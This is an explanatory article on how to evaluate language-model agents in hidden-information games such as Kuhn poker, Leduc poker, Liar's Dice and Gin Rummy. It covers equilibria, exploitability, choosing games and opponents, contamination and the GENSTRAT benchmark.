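# Evaluating language-model agents against mixed opponents in games of hidden information

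## Games of hidden information and the agents that play them

In a game of hidden information, players have to move without knowing some facts about the game's state. A poker player can't see an opponent's cards. In Liar's Dice, each player rolls dice under a cup and then bids on the dice under all the cups. In Werewolf, a minority knows who the werewolves are, while everyone else has to work it out from talk and votes. Game theorists call these imperfect-information games to distinguish them from chess and Go, where both players see the whole position.

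Computer scientists have tested programs on poker for decades. More recently they have begun to test language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to respond to text in writing. A common motive, given in *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026), is that developers are putting such models into roles like clinical triage, where the model sees only part of the situation, chance intervenes, other parties may work against it and mistakes have serious consequences. Small games share most of these features, and a computer can calculate correct play in them, so an evaluator can compare what a player did with what it ought to have done. But what a player ought to have done can be defined in more than one way, as a game with three cards shows.

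### Kuhn poker

In 1950 the mathematician Harold Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* reduced poker to a game small enough to solve completely. The deck has only a jack, a queen and a king, with the king highest. Each of the two players puts one chip into the pot (the ante) and draws a card, and the third card stays face down. The first player either passes or bets one more chip.

If the first player passes, the second player can pass or bet. If both pass, the player with the higher card wins one chip from the other. If the second player bets, the first player must either fold and lose the ante or call by matching the bet. If the first player opens with a bet, the second player has the same choice. After a call, both players show their cards, and the player with the higher card wins two chips. With six possible deals and five possible betting sequences, a hand can go thirty ways.

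In Kuhn poker, a player who holds the queen knows that the opponent has either the jack or the king, but not which. These two game states form one information set, which is the set of all states that a player cannot tell apart when it has to move. The player must therefore treat them alike. Each player has six information sets. The first player has one for each of the three cards at the opening, and one for each card after passing and facing a bet. The second player has one for each card after a pass, and one for each card after a bet. A policy, also called a strategy, gives the probability of each legal action at each information set. Every information set in Kuhn poker has two legal actions, so six probabilities fully describe how a player acts in one seat.

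Some of those numbers have to lie strictly between 0 and 1. If the second player, after a pass, bets with the king but never with the jack, a first player with the queen can fold to every bet, and the king never wins more than the ante from the queen. If the second player also bets with every jack, the queen should always call, and each bluff against a queen loses two chips. An opponent who knows either rule can profit from it, so the second player should bluff with the jack only some of the time.

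A short calculation gives the bluffing rate. If the second player always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack with probability b, a first player who holds the queen and faces a bet is up against the jack with probability b/(1 + b) and the king with probability 1/(1 + b). Calling wins or loses two chips, so it earns 2(b − 1)/(1 + b) on average, while folding earns −1. The two are equal when b = 1/3. At that rate, one bet in four is a bluff, and the first player gains nothing by calling more or less often.

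Kuhn applied this reasoning to the whole game and found every equilibrium, meaning every pair of policies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. The second player has only one equilibrium policy, while the first player has one for each probability α, between 0 and 1/3, of bluffing with the jack.

| Card | First player, opening | First player, after passing and facing a bet | Second player, after a pass | Second player, facing a bet |
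|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | bet with probability α | fold | bet with probability 1/3 | fold |
| Queen | pass | call with probability α + 1/3 | pass | call with probability 1/3 |
| King | bet with probability 3α | call | bet | call |

At equilibrium the first player loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average, whatever α is. The case α = 0, where the first player always passes, is the easiest to check:

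- With the jack it always loses its ante, so it earns −1.
- With the queen it averages 2/3 against the jack and −4/3 against the king, which makes −1/3.
- With the king it averages 4/3 against the jack, thanks to the bluffs it calls, and 1 against the queen, which makes 7/6.

The mean of −1, −1/3 and 7/6 is −1/18. Kuhn attributed this disadvantage to having to act first. In an evaluation, an agent therefore has to play both seats equally often, so that equilibrium play against equilibrium play averages zero.

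Kuhn's payoff matrix also shows how much a player can lose by never randomising. The first player's best deterministic policy guarantees no more than −1/6 of a chip per hand, compared with −1/18 at equilibrium. The second player's best deterministic guarantee is also −1/6, compared with +1/18 at equilibrium. Averaged over the two seats, any deterministic player therefore stands to lose at least a sixth of a chip per hand to an opponent who knows its policy. These results apply when the bet equals the ante. Kuhn found that when the bet is twice the ante, the need to bluff disappears, both players have deterministic equilibrium policies, and the value of the game is zero.

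### Best response and exploitability

Write u₁(σ₁, σ₂) for the first player's average winnings per hand when the first player follows policy σ₁ and the second follows σ₂. Kuhn poker is zero-sum, meaning that one player wins exactly what the other loses, so u₂ = −u₁. A best response to σ₂ is a policy that earns the most against it:

σ₁ is a best response to σ₂ if u₁(σ₁, σ₂) ≥ u₁(τ, σ₂) for every policy τ.

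A Nash equilibrium is a pair (σ₁, σ₂) in which each policy is a best response to the other. A two-player zero-sum game may have many equilibria, but they all give the first player the same average winnings. That number is the value of the game, v, and in Kuhn poker v = −1/18. Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of equilibrium. It is the amount that a best-responding opponent wins beyond the opponent's own share of the value, which is −v:

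exploitability(σ₁) = max over τ of u₂(σ₁, τ) − (−v).

An equilibrium policy has zero exploitability. For an agent that plays both seats, the natural measure is the average over the two seats. The game's value cancels in this average because it is −1/18 in one seat and +1/18 in the other.

Published exploitability figures follow different conventions. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) averages the amounts each player could gain by switching to a best response. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds the two players' best-response winnings, so the same pair of policies gets a number twice as large. Under either convention, the calculation for Kuhn poker is exact and quick because some deterministic policy is always a best response, and each player has only 2⁶ = 64 deterministic policies to try. Full-size poker has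 far too many to try them all. Nobody has written down a language model's policy, so evaluators can only estimate its exploitability from samples of its play.

### What two weak bots give away

Two very simple opponents illustrate these definitions in chips. The always-bet bot bets whenever it can and calls every bet, whatever card it holds. The folder never bets and folds to every bet.

The always-bet bot bets with every card, so its bet gives no information about which card it holds. With the jack, the best response is to fold and lose 1, since calling would lose 2. With the queen, calling averages 0 because the bot is equally likely to hold the jack or the king, and this is better than losing 1 by folding. With the king, calling wins 2. The mean of −1, 0 and 2 is 1/3, and the result is the same in both seats, so a best response earns 0.333 chips per hand.

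An equilibrium player earns less because it folds the queen too often. In the second seat it calls with the queen one time in three and averages −2/3 with that card instead of 0, so it earns (−1 − 2/3 + 2)/3 = 1/9, or 0.111 per hand. It also earns 1/9 in the first seat for every value of α, because a higher α loses more on bluffs with the jack but gains the same amount on calls with the queen. Equilibrium play therefore earns a third of the maximum possible.

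The folder is a more extreme case. Betting every hand wins the folder's ante every time, so the best response earns 1.000 per hand. In the second seat, the equilibrium player bets with every king but only a third of its jacks, and earns 2/9. In the first seat it earns 2α/3, which ranges from 0 to 2/9. The average over the two seats is 1/9 + α/3, or between 0.111 and 0.222. All these equilibrium policies are equally safe, but the best of them earns twice as much against the folder as the worst.

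Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, used both bots as opponents for a poker agent they trained, and they report the same best-response figures. Their figure for the equilibrium player against the folder is 0.144, which corresponds to α = 0.1, but their text states that they used α = 1/3, which gives 0.222.

### Three meanings of strategic competence

Calling a player strategically competent may mean that it is hard to exploit, or that it earns a lot from its opponent pool, the opponents it actually meets. *Poker Arena* (2026), a benchmark for language models, describes these as the two aims of poker theory and notes a tension between them, since equilibrium play cannot lose in the long run but wins less than it could against weak opponents. Neither aim quite covers the ability to work out how a new opponent plays and adjust.

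Kuhn poker is small enough that we can calculate results for all three. The equilibrium player with α = 0.1 and the always-bet bot are now contestants, alongside an adapting player that plays sessions of 100 hands. The adapting player follows the equilibrium policy for the first 20 hands while it observes its opponent, then switches to the best response to whichever of the two weak bots it has recognised. Twenty hands are plenty to distinguish them, since one always bets and the other never does.

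| Contestant | Exploitability, per hand | Earns from the folder | Earns from the always-bet bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium player | 0 | 0.144 | 0.111 |
| Always-bet bot | 0.333 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Adapting player | at least 0.238 | 0.829 | 0.289 |

Each column has a different winner. The equilibrium player is the only one that nobody can exploit. In a pool of folders, the always-bet bot earns about seven times as much as the equilibrium player, because betting every hand happens to be the best response to a folder. The adapting player comes second in that pool because it takes 20 hands to learn to bet every hand. When the opponent changes, the always-bet bot can't adjust, while the adapting player finds the new best response and earns the most.

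The adapting player is exploitable because an opponent can mislead it, a risk that any adaptive agent faces. An opponent who knew its rule could fold for 20 hands, losing about 2.9 chips. The adapting player would then play like the always-bet bot, and the opponent could win 0.333 chips a hand from it for the remaining 80 hands, or 26.7 chips. The opponent's net gain would be 23.8 chips per session, or 0.238 per hand. A more careful player would keep checking whether its opponent had changed, but would win less from opponents who really do fold.

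The same split appears in trained agents. Murgoci and colleagues gave their agent, a neural network, a record of all earlier hands against the same opponent. With the record, it won about 0.38 chips per hand in Kuhn poker against seven scripted bots it had also played in training. When the researchers blanked out the record and changed nothing else, it won 0.09. Equilibrium play wins 0.079 against the same bots, and a best response to each would average 0.406. So nearly all of the agent's advantage over equilibrium play came from using the record to adapt to its opponents.

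The agent had trained against those opponents, however. Against seven bots that had no part in its training, it won 0.10 per hand with the record and 0.03 without it, while equilibrium play wins 0.038. This second pool is a better test of adapting to unfamiliar opponents, and the record still helps, though the gain in chips is much smaller. This is partly because several of the bots play well enough that even a perfect opponent could win little from them.

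The choice of opponent can also reverse a ranking of language models. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had several models play limit Texas hold'em, a full-deck form of poker with fixed bet sizes, against bots trained in different ways. Against one bot, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini won 43 chips over 100 games, while OpenAI's o4-mini lost 105. Against another, GPT-4.1-mini broke even and o4-mini won 111. Luck probably accounts for some of this, since 100 games is a small sample for poker, but we would expect the same pattern if each model's habits suited a different opponent.

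### The players

The folder and the always-bet bot are scripted bots, which follow hand-written rules. Their weaknesses are known exactly, so they are useful for checking whether an agent can spot and exploit a particular mistake. An RL bot learns its policy through reinforcement learning. It plays a very large number of games, usually against copies of itself, and shifts towards the actions that led to better results. Its weaknesses are not chosen by anyone and are often unknown.

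A solver bot follows an approximate equilibrium, usually computed by counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). The program plays the game against itself over many rounds. At every information set it keeps a running total for each action, called the regret, of how much more it would have won by always taking that action there than it won with the policies it used. In the next round it chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. If the regret is 3 for calling and 1 for folding, it calls three times in four. The regrets are called "counterfactual" because each information set is weighted by how likely chance and the opponent are to bring the game there, assuming the player itself does everything to reach it.

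In counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), the average policy over all rounds approaches an equilibrium, though the policy in any single round can be poor. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) gives the guarantee for two-player zero-sum games. If each player's regret, averaged over the rounds, is at most ε, neither player can gain more than 2ε by switching away from its average policy. The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds, though CFR converges much faster in practice.

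Measuring exploitability can reveal errors in a solver. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* used Kuhn poker to compare two versions of CFR with fictitious play, an older method in which each player repeatedly best-responds to the other's average past play. The implementation of fictitious play got stuck at an exploitability of 0.33. When it computed best responses, it treated the opponent's possible cards as equally likely, ignoring what a bet reveals about the card.

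In large games, a solver bot can also be far from equilibrium. Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, the two-player game in which a player may bet any number of chips, has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. The competition bots of the mid-2010s solved a smaller version that grouped similar hands together and allowed only a few bet sizes. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) tested four of them against local best response, an opponent that is given the bot's action probabilities and looks one move ahead. Its winnings are a lower bound on the bot's exploitability, because a perfect opponent would win at least as much. Local best response won more than three big blinds per hand from each bot (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand), compared with the 0.75 it would have won if the bot had folded every hand.

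The approximations soon improved. DeepStack is a program that recomputes its policy during play instead of looking it up in a solution of a smaller game. *DeepStack* (2017) reports tests in which local best response lost at least 0.35 big blinds per hand to the program. The program may still be exploitable, because local best response gives only a lower bound on exploitability and can miss flaws that a more thorough search would find.

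The last kind of player is the language-model agent. A model only turns text into text, so it needs a harness to describe the game to it, extract a legal move from its reply and decide what happens when the reply contains none. The harness is everything between the model and the game, including prompts, memory, tools, parser, retries and time limits. Kingston and colleagues similarly define their agents as models placed in a game through a fixed interface. The AI company Anthropic points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. In game theory, an agent counts as a different player if a new prompt changes how often it bluffs.

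The harness settings also determine whether the agent can randomise. In one part of their study, Kingston and colleagues ran their models at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next word. The same prompt then leads to the same move, barring technical noise. If the prompt depends only on the current hand, the agent's policy is deterministic, which in Kuhn poker is enough to make it exploitable for at least a sixth of a chip per hand.

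### Why a win rate against one opponent does not measure strength

A win rate measures how one policy does against one other policy, and a weak policy can do well in such a match. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock breaks even against an equilibrium player, who picks each option a third of the time, but loses every game to anyone who notices the pattern. In Kuhn poker, a bot that bets and calls only with the king breaks exactly even with the equilibrium player over the two seats, according to figures from Murgoci and colleagues, although a best response would win 0.25 chips per hand from it. Two strong programs can also be nearly even head-to-head while one does far worse against a third opponent. Slumbot and Act1 came second and third in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, and according to *DeepStack* their matches against each other were too close to separate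 them, with a margin of less than 2 big blinds per 100 hands. Yet local best response won 130 big blinds per 100 hands more from Slumbot than from Act1.

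## Choosing the game

Evaluators can calculate exploitability exactly only in a two-player zero-sum game that is small enough to solve. Games that are larger, have more players or include conversation can test skills that small ones leave out, but evaluators then have to judge agents by their results against particular opponents. How well known the game is also matters, because its solution may be in the model's training data.

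### Small games and large ones

Besides Kuhn poker, researchers often use Leduc poker, Goofspiel, Dark Hex and Liar's Dice. Leduc poker has six cards in three ranks and two betting rounds, with a public card revealed between the rounds. In Goofspiel, players hold identical sets of numbered cards and secretly bid one card at a time for a series of prizes. In Dark Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board with stones but can't see the opponent's. Kingston and colleagues used small versions of all five games.

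| Game | Information sets, both seats | Longest play, in moves | Chance | Model calls for 100 samples per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 12 | 3 | deal | 1,200 |
| Dark Hex, four cells | 134 | 7 | none | 13,400 |
| Goofspiel, four cards | 162 | 6 | none | 16,200 |
| Leduc poker | 936 | 8 | deal, public card | 93,600 |
| Liar's Dice, one die each | 24,576 | 13 | roll | 2,457,600 |

The last column shows how many model calls it would take to estimate a model's whole policy by sampling its choice 100 times at every information set.

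The number of information sets grows quickly. In Liar's Dice with one six-sided die per player, there are 12 possible bids. Each bid must be higher than the last, so any subset of the 12 is a possible history. That makes 2¹² histories for each of the six values of a player's own die, or 24,576 information sets. With two five-sided dice per player, there are 20 bids and 15 different hands, which makes about 16 million information sets. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes exact exploitability for that version and for a 3×3 form of Dark Hex, but could not do so for larger versions of either. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) gives a running time of 30 to 90 seconds for games of this size, but that applies to neural networks that output their action probabilities directly. A language model would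 need about 1.6 billion calls.

The same paper explains why success in very small games may not carry over to large ones. A player does well in a small game by getting a handful of probabilities almost exactly right, since the same situations recur. In full-size poker, a player has to act sensibly in situations it has never seen before.

### Luck

Chance makes a game larger. According to *Subgame solving without common knowledge* (2021), four-card Goofspiel has 162 information sets if the prizes come in a fixed order and 3,608 if the order is random.

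Chance also makes evaluation expensive. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports costs for the ten-game suite of Game Arena, a platform run by Google DeepMind and Kaggle on which language models play each other. A Dark Hex game cost about 78 cents and a poker match about $35. A single poker hand cost less than a Dark Hex game, at 35 cents, but one hand is weak evidence of skill, so a match consists of 100 hands, and a pair of models may play up to 200 matches. Poker accounted for 72.5% of the suite's $1.44 million cost.

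Games without chance have the opposite problem. If two agents always answer the same prompt with the same move, they will keep replaying one game, and the repeats add no information. Strong models come close to this. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) chose points in their card games where equilibrium play randomises and gave each model the same prompt ten times at each one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra varied its answer at only 9% of these points. Evaluators can avoid repeated games by varying the starting position or the opponents. They also need to swap seats, because the first player won 61.6% of 2,424 Dark Hex games on Game Arena.

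### More players and free conversation

With three or more players, an equilibrium policy no longer protects the player who follows it. Suppose three players show heads or tails at once, and a player who differs from the other two pays each of them one chip. If everyone chooses at random, each player averages zero and nobody can gain by deviating, so this is an equilibrium. Everyone always showing heads is also an equilibrium. But a player who chooses at random against two who always show heads differs from them half the time and loses an average of one chip per round. Exploitability therefore has no simple counterpart in games like Werewolf, and a score shows only how an agent did in one particular group.

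Free conversation also makes a game harder to evaluate. Solvers need a list of every legal move, and a program can list the bets in poker but not everything a player might say. A good result may also reflect fluent writing more than sound inference. In a negotiation, the evaluator must choose what to score. Shadarevian and colleagues built a contract negotiation with messages and compared its rankings with their main leaderboard. The rank correlation (1 means the same order) was 0.82 when models were scored on their own earnings, but only 0.54 when they were scored on the total value the two sides created.

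### Famous games and contamination

Early benchmarks relied on well-known games; *GTBench* (2024) used ten. A model's training data may include the rules, strategy guides and even complete solutions of such games, which researchers call contamination. The solution to Kuhn poker, for example, has been in print since 1950. Because companies seldom disclose their training data, *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) argues that crediting a good score to reasoning is speculative.

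Renaming a game doesn't always stop a model from recognising it. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), models played tic-tac-toe under several disguises, including one that recast it as a game about a magic square. They often recognised the game under the milder disguises and much less often under the heavier ones, yet they played about equally well. Memorised positions may therefore matter less than feared, but researchers can't rule out their influence when a model has recognised the game.

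*Cards Against Contamination* (Alrashed, Wang and Orabona, 2026) introduces TCG-Bench, a two-player trading card game in which each player starts with 10 life points and tries to reduce the other's to zero. The program that runs the game is public, but the researchers keep the 30 cards used for testing secret and can replace them if they leak. The opponent has adjustable strength. Before each move, it tries every legal option in k games of simulated random play, then picks the one that won most often. Raising k from 1 to 1,000 cut the models' average win rate from 35.8% to 2.5%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the paper reports that they did worse than a player who moves at random, so these figures are weak evidence about current models.

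To show that contamination matters, the researchers trained a small model, SmolLM3-3B, on 10,000 examples, 2,000 of them from the game. Its win rate at k = 5 rose from 16% to 30%. However, the baseline was the model before any extra training, and the examples also teach the model to write its moves in the required format. Format alone can make that much difference. When the researchers accepted looser formats, the win rate of the much larger Qwen3-235B rose from about 20% to 33% at k = 2.

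Secret cards have limits too. A model has to read a card's description to play it, so anyone who tests a model on a company's servers sends the cards to that company. Replacing the cards may also change the difficulty. Against the same opponent and under the looser format rules, Qwen3-235B won about 33% of games with the secret cards and 19% with a public set, so scores from before and after a replacement may not be comparable.

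### GENSTRAT: generating new games

Shadarevian and colleagues went further with GENSTRAT, a program that generates whole two-player zero-sum card games with hidden information. It randomly chooses the deck, the hand sizes, the betting order and a sequence of phases, which may be betting rounds, auctions, simultaneous moves or chances to look at hidden cards. Some phases take place only under certain conditions. The program assembles the rulebook from ready-made descriptions of these parts. It then rejects games that play badly, such as those in which one seat wins more than 65% of decided deals under random play. Of 12,351 attempts, 2,000 passed.

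In one of these games, the deck holds the 10, jack, queen and king of two suits, and each player gets three cards. Between two betting rounds, a player may peek at an opponent's card, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip. The player with the higher total of card ranks wins, but a pair of jacks adds 3 points and each king subtracts 3.

The researchers describe each game by five measures of complexity, which they compute by simulating play between simple policies:

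- **State space** is the logarithm of the number of different situations that players reach in 3,000 random deals.
- **Temporal contingency** is how much the comparison between possible actions depends on the unseen cards and later play.
- **Opponent dependence** is how much that comparison changes with the opponent's policy.
- **Information** is how much a simple search program loses if it ignores its own cards when it imagines possible deals.
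- **Precision** is how much worse the alternatives closest to the best action are, such as a slightly larger bet.

Temporal contingency is the share of the variance in payoff at a decision that comes from the interaction between the action and the circumstances, meaning the unseen cards and everyone's later play. It is calculated as I/(A + C + I) and averaged over decisions, where A, C and I are the parts of the variance due to the action, the circumstances and their interaction. Despite its name, it doesn't isolate planning, since a game of guessing a hidden coin in a single move gets the maximum score of 1.

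From the 2,000 games, the researchers picked 50 that differed as much as possible on an earlier set of six measures. Nine models played in April and May 2026 and three more in September, for 40,412 matches in total. Each match was a single deal, which the two models repeated with the seats swapped. The researchers then fitted a strength to each model so that the difference between two models' strengths predicts the difference in chips won. GPT-6 Astra came first with +0.72 and Llama 3.3 70B last with −2.56. The gap between the best and worst models was 1.8 chips in the third of the games with the least temporal contingency and 5.0 in the third with the most, though higher stakes probably explain part of the increase.

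Models of nearly equal average strength had different profiles. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro finished 0.01 chips apart, but GPT-5.4's estimated advantage grew by 0.37 chips for each standard deviation increase in temporal contingency, while Gemini's grew by 0.14. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at +0.45, but in ten further card games without betting, Fable came second of ten models and Sonnet seventh. The exact places are uncertain because there were only 440 matches in all.

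Some of the variation follows no trend in the five measures, and Shadarevian and colleagues call this local jaggedness. They predict a model's strength on each game from its strength on the other 49, using a smooth function of the five measures. Jaggedness is what remains of the prediction errors after they subtract the sampling noise:

J = √(variance of the errors − average sampling variance), or 0 if the difference is negative.

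Scores are in units of the standard deviation of a game's payoff under random play. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.35, Qwen 3.5 scored 0.17, and the strongest spring models scored between 0.08 and 0.12. The method can't detect differences below about 0.1, so it identifies Llama as erratic but doesn't rank the strong models.

Of the 50 games, 27 were solved. On these, five leading models broke even against equilibrium play, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. An equilibrium opponent therefore no longer separates the best models, even though a model that breaks even can still be exploitable, like the Kuhn bot that bets only with the king. Most of the games that best separated these models were too large to solve.

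Knowledge of poker doesn't seem to explain the ranking. Once the researchers controlled for the five measures, a game's similarity to Kuhn or Leduc poker did not predict how closely its results matched the overall ranking. The ranking also held in ten new games, with a rank correlation of 0.96 between predictions and results. However, a high correlation is easier to get when the pool includes models as far apart as GPT-6 Astra and Llama 3.3 70B.

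Unfamiliar games have drawbacks too, because models have to learn them from a rulebook. The rulebooks run from 8,600 to almost 39,000 characters, and their length accounted for more than half of Llama's apparent weakness in games with many situations. Checks found that 34 of the 50 rulebooks left out or misstated a detail, though reruns with corrected text moved no model by more than one place in the ranking. The models had no memory of earlier deals, so the tournament could not test whether they learn how an opponent plays.

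### Rating the skills that a game requires

For the Game Arena suite, Plomecka and colleagues asked fifteen AI researchers who specialise in games or play them keenly to rate the skills each game requires, from 0 to 5 on six dimensions. The researchers skipped games they did not know. The table shows the five games with hidden information. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

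| Game | Planning | Tactics | Spatial | Belief | Social | Language | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | 2.93 | 2.73 | 0.80 | 4.93 | 4.07 | 0.80 | 15 | 0.62 |
| Bargaining | 2.14 | 2.00 | 0.29 | 4.14 | 4.14 | 1.14 | 7 | 0.70 |
| Word Association | 1.22 | 1.56 | 0.44 | 3.11 | 3.89 | 4.56 | 9 | 0.67 |
| Coin Game | 3.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 3 | 0.44 |
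| Dark Hex | 4.25 | 3.25 | 3.50 | 3.25 | 1.75 | 0.00 | 4 | 0.34 |

Agreement over all ten games was 0.745, raised by well-known games like chess (0.81). The averages for Dark Hex and the Coin Game are little more than the opinions of three or four people.

Ratings like these can reveal gaps in a suite. For example, only Word Association is rated above 1.2 for language, and the talking in it is between teammates, so the suite hardly tests deception in conversation. The ratings are much weaker evidence about models. Plomecka and colleagues compute a model's score for a skill by averaging its results over the games, weighted by how much each game requires that skill. A model that wins at poker for any reason therefore gets credit for reasoning about beliefs. Gemini 4 Carbon gets the top score for all six skills, even though it had not played poker, the game with the highest belief rating, and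 finished last of 39 models in one of the board games. The scores are also relative, because the best model in the pool always gets 1 and the worst 0.

### Matching the game to the question

1. To find out how hard an agent is to exploit, use a two-player zero-sum game in which the budget covers sampling at every information set. Kuhn poker is enough to check the harness, and Leduc poker is a more serious test.
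2. To find out how much an agent earns from a pool, first calculate or estimate what equilibrium play and a best response would each earn from every opponent. If the two are close, choose another game or other opponents, because there is little to gain by exploiting these.
3. To test adaptation, make the same calculation, then let the agent play many hands against one opponent with a record of the earlier hands.
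4. To support a claim about strategic skill in general, use a dozen games or more, including new ones with carefully checked rulebooks. When Shadarevian and colleagues drew random sets of five games, one set in twenty had a rank correlation of 0.68 or less with the full ranking. For sets of twelve, that figure was 0.78.
5. Add more players or free conversation only if the claim is about coalitions, persuasion or deception.

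## Choosing the opponents

An opponent reveals only the mistakes that it punishes. In Kuhn poker, for example, an always-bet bot calls every bet, so it takes chips from an agent that bluffs but doesn't punish one that never bluffs. Kingston and colleagues therefore tested each of their models against four opponents: the always-bet bot, an RL bot, a solver bot and a Bayesian best-responder, which infers the hidden cards from the betting and picks the most profitable move. Other studies use random players, search bots, other language models and programs from past competitions.

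| Opponent | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random player | An agent that can't play the game at all | Differences between competent agents | Almost none |
| Scripted bot | Whether the agent exploits a known flaw | How it copes with other styles of play | Almost none after the rules are written |
| RL bot | Weakness against tactics that nobody thought to script | How the agent would fare against the worst possible opponent | Hours or more of training, then almost none |
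| Search bot | Moves that lose to a few steps of lookahead | Reliable evidence about bluffing | Seconds per move |
| Solver bot | Moves that lose chips even to equilibrium play | Whether the agent can exploit others | One long computation, then little |
| Bayesian best-responder | Betting that gives away the agent's cards, if its model of the agent is right | Habits that are missing from its model | A calculation at every move |
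| Other language models | How models compare with each other | Skill on a fixed scale | Seconds and cents per move |
| Past competition entry | Progress from one date to another | Flaws that the entry shares with the agent | Little, as long as the software still runs |

### Random players

A random player picks each legal move with equal probability. An agent that loses to it over many games has probably misread the rules or has a faulty harness. Beating it is only weak evidence of skill. In *RuleSmith* (2026), a study of game balancing, language models with 8 billion and 2 billion parameters both won every game against a random player, so the results could not show which was better.

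Testing against a random player can even rank agents in the wrong order. In Kuhn poker, an equilibrium player wins between 0.111 and 0.167 chips per hand, depending on α, from an opponent who tosses a coin at every decision. The always-bet bot wins 0.375 from the same opponent, although it loses a third of a chip per hand to a best response. Constant betting does well here because the random player folds to half the bets it faces, even when it holds the king.

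### A scripted expert as a yardstick

In Gin Rummy, each player holds ten cards and tries to arrange them into sets of equal rank and runs in one suit. The cards left over are called deadwood. A player can knock to end the hand once their deadwood is worth ten points or less, or keep playing for gin, which means having no deadwood and earns a bonus.

Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani (2026), in *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong*, wrote a scripted expert for this game. The expert takes the face-up card only if that reduces its deadwood, discards whichever card leaves the least deadwood, and knocks as soon as it can. It ignores what the opponent may be holding. It can play 600 games in about two minutes.

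The researchers used the expert to evaluate small neural networks that they had trained by reinforcement learning in more than a hundred runs. These agents beat a random player over 99% of the time and broke even with copies of themselves, so they looked fully trained on those two measures, but the expert beat every one of them, in 70% to 99% of games. Combining all the training methods that helped raised the best win rate against the expert from about 30% to 34%. The 34% is slightly inflated because the researchers used results against the expert to choose which version of the agent to keep, though they never trained on the expert's games.

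Results against the random player also barely reflected the most important choice in the game, whether to knock or hold out for gin. Agents rewarded for knocking beat the random player 99.4% of the time, and agents rewarded for gin beat it 98.3% of the time. But when the researchers changed the expert to hold out for gin, its win rate against their earlier self-play champion fell from 70% to 15%.

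An opponent used as a yardstick has to be fixed and reasonably strong, but it doesn't have to be perfect. Where no expert exists, Kelidari and colleagues recommend choosing one or more earlier agents and freezing them before the comparison begins. A single expert still represents only one style of play, so an agent could learn to beat early knocking, for example, without getting better at the rest of the game.

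Deliberately bad scripted bots are useful too, because they show how much an agent fails to win. *ICM Out! Better Tournament Strategy from Computed Continuations, vs. Solvers and LLMs* (2026) tested computed policies for poker tournaments in situations where a player either bets everything or folds. One scripted opponent bet everything with only its best 10% of hands. One policy fell about $9,860 short of the best possible play for the hand against this opponent, 26 times the gap against a solver-based opponent.

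### Search bots

A search bot simulates many continuations of the game before each move and picks the move that does best. In chess it can start each simulation from the position on the board. In a game of hidden information it has to guess what it can't see, usually by dealing the unseen cards at random before each simulation. The opponent in TCG-Bench is a simple example that plays out k random games per option. A more elaborate version, information-set tree search, stores the results of all simulations in one tree, organised by what the player can see.

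Kelidari and colleagues ran two forms of such a search against their Gin Rummy expert. The fair form redealt the hidden cards before every simulation and won 10% of games with 10 simulations per move and 26% with 120. The oracle form searched from the real position, including the opponent's hand, and won 41% with 10 simulations per move and 85% with 120.

Part of this gap comes from an error called strategy fusion. Suppose a player in Kuhn poker holds the queen and faces a bet from the always-bet bot. If the bot has the jack, calling wins 2 chips, and if it has the king, folding loses only 1. A search that picks the best move separately in each case values the position at (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 chips. But the player doesn't know which card the bot has, so it must choose one move for both cases. The best move is to call, which averages 0 chips. The oracle avoids this error because it searches only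 the actual deal, so the gap between 26% and 85% overstates how much knowing the hidden cards alone helps.

In a separate test, the researchers gave a learning agent the opponent's hand as an extra input. The agent won 24.7% of games against the expert, compared with 25.5% without it. Seeing the cards didn't help the agent, so missing information doesn't explain its weakness.

The main danger for an evaluator is building an oracle by accident. A search bot normally works on a copy of the game, and the copy contains the real hidden cards unless the program reshuffles them. One check is to change the opponent's cards, keep everything the bot can see the same, and compare its choices. The comparison needs many runs because the bot's simulations are random.

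The strength of a search bot also varies greatly between games. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames*, tested 12 combinations of model and harness on ten German-style board games, including Splendor and Azul, with three players per match. They score a player by the share of opponents it finishes ahead of, counting a tie as half. They ran three programs without language models as baselines, each against pairs of language-model agents:

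| Baseline | Average score | Worst game | Best game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random player | 0.8% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Scripted heuristic | 10.0% | 0% | 50.0% |
| Information-set tree search | 44.6% | 0% | 83.3% |

The language-model agents averaged between 16.0% and 75.6% in the main tournament, and the search bot would have come eighth among them. It failed completely in Wingspan but scored better than most of the models in Brass: Birmingham. Single-game scores are rough, since each baseline played only six matches per game and finishing ahead of one more opponent adds 8.3 points. Still, a search bot that is a serious opponent in one game may be little better than a random player in another, so evaluators have to check its strength in each game they use.

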